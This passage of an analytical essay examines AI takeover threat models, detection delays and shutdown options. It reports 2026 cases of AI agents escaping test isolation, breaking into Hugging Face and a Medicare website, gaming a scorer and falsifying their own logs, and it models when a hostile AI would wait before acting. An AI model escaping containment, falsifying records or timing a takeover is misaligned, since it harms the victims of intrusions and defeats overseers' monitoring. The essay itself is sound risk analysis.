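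Companies could make less obvious requests for ordinary commercial reasons. A chipmaker that pays an AI to run its plant gives the AI practice it would need for a takeover. One commenter under the AI Impacts post complained that Heninger had not tried to imagine ways an AI could get around the difficulties. For instance, an AI might learn chipmaking from one customer and grid maintenance from another, and neither customer would see anything strange.

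Companies might welcome a robot build-up. In the 2023 LessWrong debate, the participant who imagined a growing robot economy expected companies to help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. Another asked whether anyone would refuse AI-developed robots that greatly raised productivity. Turchin had argued in the post that began the debate that people would see an ordinary robot build-up and attack it before the AI could finish. In the comments, he agreed that a capable AI would find ways to avoid provoking air strikes, perhaps by building the kind of humanoid robots that companies want for factory work.

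He still thought the United States might launch an all-out strike if it saw signs that a misaligned AI was taking over another country. Another participant replied that nobody would know whether an AI was misaligned when it took over decision-making. This is a serious problem for Heninger's argument, which seemed not to require people to judge the AI's intentions. If thousands of companies are building robot factories, people can see them all but still have to work out which ones are dangerous.

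Recognising a hostile factory could be hard even with a good warning sign. Suppose there are 10,000 automated factories and a hostile AI secretly controls one. Inspectors look for a suspicious feature that the hostile factory certainly has and only 1% of the others share. They will flag about 101 factories, and about 100 of those will be harmless. Closing them all might be sensible if the alternative is extinction, but the owners of the harmless factories would truthfully say that they had done nothing wrong.

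The same sign also becomes less informative as robots become common. Manufacturers still make few humanoids, so an order for a million from an unknown company would surprise the industry now. In ten years such an order might be routine. If ordinary commercial growth comes first, a hostile AI could expand without standing out.

An AI that built robot factories openly would risk exposure, because owners, tax officials and safety inspectors could visit and engineers could examine the machines. If it built secretly, the discovery of a hidden factory would be strong evidence of bad intentions, because ordinary companies rarely need to hide one. People could therefore investigate robot factories, unlike invisible replicators, but it is less certain that anyone would investigate a popular and profitable business. One participant in the debate expected people to dismiss anyone who tried as a conspiracy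 theorist.

### Why signs might not show when a takeover will start

Karnofsky guessed that people would see some warning signs, such as scattered incidents in which AI systems tried to cause trouble, but none serious enough to make the world stop using AI. He doubted that these signs would let people stop a takeover early, and compared a takeover to a civil war or revolution. Those conflicts also have warning signs, but people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

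The comparison depends on what each rebel expects the others to do. A person who rebels alone will probably go to prison, so many would-be rebels behave normally until they think enough others will join them. An observer might know for years that a country is unstable without being able to predict the month of the uprising. Such signs are a good reason to prepare, but they don't reliably show how much time is left.

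One reader of Karnofsky's post replied that people could change just as quickly. Unlike a civil war, which divides a population into groups with competing interests, an AI takeover would hurt nearly everyone, so people would have a strong shared reason to fight back. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, because humanity often fails to cooperate on global problems. The objection also assumes that people would agree that a takeover had begun.

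AIs may also find it harder than human rebels to organise in secret, because whoever owns the computers they run on can record what they write to one another. But the records help only if the owner reads them, and copies of the same AI might predict one another's behaviour well enough to need few messages.

### Would an AI wait?

An AI that expects people to stop it has an obvious reason to do nothing suspicious until they can't. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, q its chance if it waits and then acts, and r the chance that it loses its opportunity in the meantime. Waiting is better for the AI if

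(1 − r) × q > p

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in two years. If there is a 30% risk that people will discover its aims or replace it before then, waiting gives it a 42% chance overall, so it has a better chance if it waits. If that risk is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it has a better chance if it acts now.

An AI might act early if it expected to lose its position soon. Companies often replace their models within months, and an AI with unusual goals might expect its successor to have different ones. It might then prefer a poor chance of taking over now to no chance later. It would have less reason to hurry if it could pass its goals on, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it designs Agent-5. Rivals can also force an AI to act early, as they do in Clymer's story.

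AIs that don't plan carefully may also reveal themselves through failed takeover attempts. These would come mainly from AIs that were weak, careless or in a hurry, and a capable, patient AI might never make one. People should therefore take a failed attempt seriously, but they can conclude much less from a year without one. One participant in the LessWrong debate joked that the best outcome would be an AI so cautious that it never judged it safe enough to attack.

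Waiting could also remove most of the physical evidence. An AI could do its job while companies installed millions of robots, then take control of them once there were enough, without having to build and hide a secret factory. This is the strongest argument here against the idea that a slow takeover would give warning, because the long build-up would be completely visible, but nothing about it would be hostile for most of that time.

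An AI that waits still gives people more time to test it, study its internal workings or train a replacement, and it has to behave well throughout. But these methods involve looking for deception directly, which Heninger thought would be difficult.

### How long did people take to notice the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into real computer systems several times without anyone asking them to. These incidents show how long the people responsible took to notice and understand the unexpected behaviour. None involved factories or robots, so we can't tell from them whether people would recognise a hostile industrial build-up.

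The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the attack in August.

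OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. Around May 26, one of its teams noticed agents using a shared software store as a message board, and some reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and the same message board, and advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

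OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling such incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. Each event had an ordinary technical explanation, and staff responded to it as a technical problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

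Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection only because its agents then did something unusual inside its own systems, which a monitoring tool detected on July 19. Staff investigating this found passwords and similar credentials belonging to Hugging Face. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. That was nine days after the attack began and more than three weeks after the June alert.

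People took much longer to notice a second intrusion, into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent got past repeated blocks and opened non-public files on June 18 (early June 19 in Australia).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after searching billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's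 office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Victim's first knowledge | By July 16, from its own detection | September 11, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI's first knowledge that its agents were responsible | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Time from start of intrusion until OpenAI told the victim | 9 days | About 12 weeks |

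OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for at least four of those 12 weeks. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email.

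OpenAI later disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), most of which had not been public before, according to Inc. Russia. The suit also claims that OpenAI failed to catch the Hugging Face attack and overlooked earlier warnings (Centrum.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented, though its own technical report describes several missed signs.

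Finding old incidents is slow partly because there are so many records to search. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to examine 50 petabytes of them, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into real systems during tests. The number of known cases at each company probably depends heavily on how hard that company has looked.

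### Were these attempts to take over?

There is no good evidence that the agents were trying to gain lasting power over people. The Medicare agent was looking for information about spending. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

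The agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions, and many recognised that it was unethical. One found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face early on July 11, and by that afternoon most of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. This is a small example of the sudden change that Karnofsky expected, although these agents came from one company and had similar tasks.

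The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the falsifications were aimed at the scorer rather than at human investigators, who would have read the same records.

The investigators nearly missed the falsified records. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they discovered them on their second-to-last day. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and stolen the answers to their test. The team had so much material that they had to rely on AI to analyse much of it, and that AI was often unreliable. These experts already knew that an attack had taken place, and they still needed days to understand what kind it was.

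Cotra considers the incident a major warning and perhaps the last clear one, because later agents may try much harder to hide. In August 2026, she thought that within six months the leading AIs would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside the company that developed them. They might then interfere with its monitoring and bring newer models into the group. The July agents had already made some progress towards being able to do this. According to Axios, they read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

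One commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information had turned out to help. Cotra's account of their motives in July is similar. The two disagree about what later agents will do, and the records of this attack can't settle that. Informed people can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the attack is a warning of takeover.

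### How much warning would such delays leave?

The agents in 2026 made little effort to hide from people, so an AI that did hide during a real takeover might stay undetected for much longer. But OpenAI ran these tests with many of its usual protections switched off, and it claims that the monitoring on its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe. People also know now that such attacks happen, so they should be quicker to suspect an AI next time.

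In the Medicare intrusion, about 12 weeks passed between the agent's first access and OpenAI's email. If people took that long to find and report a takeover, everyone in Yudkowsky's scenario would have been dead for 11 weeks by then. In *AI 2027*, where the AI needs three or four months to gain control, the delay would use up at least two-thirds of that time. In Clymer's story, it would use up about a quarter of the ten months. If the AI needed three years to become self-sufficient and could not take control before then, the delay would use up less than a tenth of the available time.

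A factory build-up would also give people many more chances to notice than an intrusion on one June night, because new buildings stay where they are and suppliers keep receiving orders. The more an AI depends on visible construction before it can take control, the stronger Heninger's argument is. The argument is weak if the AI can take control first through networks and people, or if it waits for companies to build the robots.

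## Would there be time to intervene, and would anyone act?

In the 2008 chapter with the one-week nanotechnology scenario, Yudkowsky also sorted safety strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone, which he regarded as practically impossible.

A majoritarian strategy, which needs most people but not everyone to cooperate, works when the few who break the rules can do only limited damage. Yudkowsky thought this was true of the world before nuclear and biological weapons. For AI, such a strategy could mean that most researchers share safe methods and the law punishes those who cause harm. But it fails if a single careless project can cause a global catastrophe.

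Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might need only a short time to obtain rapid infrastructure, so the future could depend on whichever AI first passed some threshold of intelligence, which he called a first-mover effect. In that case, everyone else's good behaviour would be no protection, and a political movement, which might take decades to build, would come too late. He concluded that somebody had to build a safe AI on the first try, before anyone else built one to a lower standard. He also thought it would be far easier to raise a hundred million dollars for such a project than to change politics worldwide.

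### What changes if the physical stage takes years?

A physical stage lasting years weakens several steps of this argument. Governments could pass emergency laws in that time, even if they couldn't build a worldwide movement. Rival AI projects could catch up, so the first AI might not decide everything. People might also survive a failed first try if they noticed the failure and could still switch the AI off.

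Yudkowsky described an easier case in which institutions can reliably tell safe AIs from unsafe ones and give the safe ones power that people can take back. If an AI depends on power stations and chip factories run by humans, people could, at least in principle, take back the power they gave it. But they would still need to be able to tell which AIs were safe.

The first-mover effect could also survive without fast factories. It requires only that the first AI gain control before anyone can stop it, and in the scenarios without nanotechnology this often takes just a few months. Yudkowsky also thought AI's intelligence would most likely jump sharply, whatever happened to manufacturing.

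He had another reason to plan for the fast case. Technical work done for that case is still useful if AI grows slowly, but a strategy designed for slow growth fails catastrophically if the first AI turns out to be decisive. This argument is convincing for technical research but less so for politics, because governments that believe any late response is hopeless have little reason to prepare one.

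### How long would the window be?

Even after people recognise a warning sign, they need time to decide what to do and then do it. The window for intervention has to be longer than this response time:

spare time = total time − delay before recognition − response time

The total time runs from the AI's first hostile step to the point when people can no longer stop it. The table uses an assumed response time of two months.

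| Case | Total time | Delay before recognition | Window | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week build-up, recognised at once | 1 week | None | 1 week | None; nearly 8 weeks too short |
| Three-year build-up, recognised at once | 36 months | None | 36 months | 34 months |
| Three-year build-up, recognised after two years | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Three-year build-up, recognised a month before the end | 36 months | 35 months | 1 month | None; 1 month too short |
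| AI gains control in four months, recognised after 12 weeks | 4 months | 12 weeks | About 5 weeks | None; over 3 weeks too short |

A one-week build-up leaves too little time to intervene, even with perfect detection. A three-year build-up leaves people plenty of spare time if they recognise it early, but a two-year delay uses up about 70% of it. The last case combines the slower end of the timetable in *AI 2027* with the delay in the Medicare intrusion. In that case, the AI may still need years to become self-sufficient, but those years don't help because people have already lost control.

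Exponential growth makes late recognition more likely. Suppose people become alarmed only when there are a quarter as many robots as the AI needs, so that two doublings remain. If each doubling takes a year, people have two years to respond. But if the build-up from one million robots to one billion takes four and a half years, and each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the last two take only about three and a half months. A two-month response would leave about seven weeks.

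Two months is only an illustration. A company might switch off its own model within an hour, while an international agreement could take years. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs are best. Officials might therefore spend much of the time available to intervene arguing about whether there was an emergency.

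### Stopping an AI in known places

The quickest way to stop an AI would be to cut the power to its data centres. This works only if people know which buildings to disconnect, the AI has no electricity supply of its own, and no copies are running elsewhere. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to any servers it had access to. If hospitals, banks and electricity grids came to rely on the same AI, switching it off could also endanger lives.

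Halting chip or robot factories would stop an AI from expanding but leave it with whatever it already had. Its processors might work for years, so this would mainly gain time, though it could gain a lot. If robots double in number every year, halting production a year earlier leaves the AI with half as many.

So few companies make advanced chips that a handful of governments could cut off the supply. They would need shipment records, inventories, or chips that report their own location to find those already sold. Halting production of humanoid robots would depend mostly on China, which makes nearly all of them. At first, a halt would mainly slow economic growth. If robots later ran farms and power stations, a long halt would also leave people without replacements for essential machines.

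DNA suppliers can compare orders with known pathogens and refuse any that match. This would be much cheaper than closing data centres, but an AI needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Screening may also miss something new, such as the proteins in Yudkowsky's scenario. Suppliers could refuse every unfamiliar sequence, but that would become expensive if AI-designed medicines made such orders routine.

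Governments could also bomb data centres or factories. They would need to know where the targets were and have armed forces that could fight without the AI's help. Fighting without that help becomes harder as armies give AI more of their planning and targeting. If the target were in a nuclear-armed country, an attack could start a nuclear war.

Human allies would make all of these measures harder. The legal owner of a data centre could go to court to keep it open, and a government that valued the AI's advice might refuse to close it, or might treat an air strike on it as an act of war. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, more than a dozen countries start using Agent-4 after the United States tries to shut it down.

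### Stopping an AI that has spread

If copies of an AI were running all over the world, closing a few data centres would not stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three emergency measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out strikes on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

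The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can induce voltages in wires high enough to destroy the electronics attached to them. Near its maximum strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.

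The strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck power grids and communications that people needed, but an AI with shielded robots and backup copies might recover.

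Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work. One approach is to shut down the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are headquartered in the United States. After a shutdown, stored copies of the records would probably keep most names working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, because names exist mainly for people's convenience.

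Another approach is to persuade or force the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. People could also disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

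Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt down and delete copies of the AI. The hunter program's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to compete for every computer. But tight human control might make the hunter too weak to win, and without that control it could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet.

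All of this concerns an AI that can already survive without human maintainers. An AI that still relied on people would be much more vulnerable to losing the power grid, but people would need the grid too, so destroying it would be a desperate measure. Selective measures, such as refusing to repair particular data centres, would be better, but people would have to know where the AI is and agree to act.

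### Who would decide, and on what evidence?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how officials might respond. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 participants, including current and former officials and researchers, played senior advisers to the US president. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

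During the first stage, the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. Participants found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services.

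Participants in the RAND exercise thought the government had little ability to shut down affected machines. They didn't know which machines to disconnect first, and they would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. The government also had no detailed plan. Once participants learned how far the AI had spread, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That judgement depends heavily on the scenario, because RAND decided in advance that the agents would be everywhere by the second stage.

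Even with a workable plan, leaders would have to decide how much evidence justified the damage. Let p be the chance that a takeover is under way, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the harm from a takeover and C the harm from the shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

Suppose a shutdown is certain to work and would do 1% as much harm as a takeover. Leaders should then act if they think the chance of a takeover is above 1%. If society later relies so heavily on AI that a shutdown would do 10% as much harm as a takeover, and would work only half the time, that threshold rises to 20%. Evidence might build up during a slow takeover, but leaders would also need more of it, so the extra time helps only if the evidence grows faster than society's dependence on AI.

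A reader who thinks extinction would be almost infinitely bad would accept a shutdown on much weaker evidence. But officials also have to consider the harm a shutdown would certainly cause, and they could expect to be blamed for it if the warning turned out to be false.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they would stop some work voluntarily. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

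The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, ending the September pause. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

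OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

These decisions are encouraging evidence that companies will make small, temporary sacrifices. Each company was dealing with its own models and could expect to resume work within weeks or release a later version instead. Stopping a takeover might mean withdrawing, perhaps permanently, an AI that millions of people used every day, while competitors kept theirs running.

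Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two steps need agreement among competitors or governments.

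The US government mostly relied on voluntary measures. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A few days earlier, Trump had said the United States would not slow down. California sued OpenAI in November, but that was months after the incidents.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. This could save time in an emergency like the one in RAND's exercises, where officials needed to know quickly whether China was responsible. But each government would still have to believe what the other told it and be willing to shut down its own systems even though a rival might keep its own running. None of these measures commits either country to such a shutdown.

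### Is prevention the only safe plan?

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter offers no defence against a hostile superintelligence except not building it. Vermeer doesn't rule out responding to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, but he found no reliable way to defeat one, so he too puts prevention first. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

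A slow extinction would not necessarily give people more time to intervene. In a comment under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a defender of the post argues that an AI with lasting control over people could take any length of time to kill them, and could even order some people to kill others.

Vermeer nevertheless opposes stopping AI development altogether. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he argues that people value AI's likely benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He also thinks an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, enough human help and secrecy, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. People could avert extinction by preventing any one of these.

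Some of the measures he recommends would also help against other dangers. They include reducing the number of nuclear weapons, watching more closely for pandemics and restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases. He estimates that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by releasing a few hundred million tonnes of those gases, but it would need industrial production on a scale that inspectors might notice. These measures would do much less to prevent an AI takeover that left people alive.

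In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience over limits on the pace of AI. They want the United States to keep as many options open as possible, whatever course AI takes. The approach is appealing if nobody can agree on a slowdown, but resilience takes time, and faster AI progress leaves less time to build it.

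Another argument for later defences is that they would work against people as well as misaligned AIs. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a dictator, a criminal or a single company might use an obedient superintelligence to take over, so making AI obedient is not enough. If society could stop any superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, even AI that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's survival. But this requires defences that can beat a superintelligence, and nobody has shown how to build them.

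Later correction could still be a useful backup. If prevention works nine times in ten, and people stop half of the AIs that get past it, the risk of a takeover falls from 10% to 5%. But if developers took less care because they were counting on the backup, and prevention worked only eight times in ten, the risk would be back at 10%.
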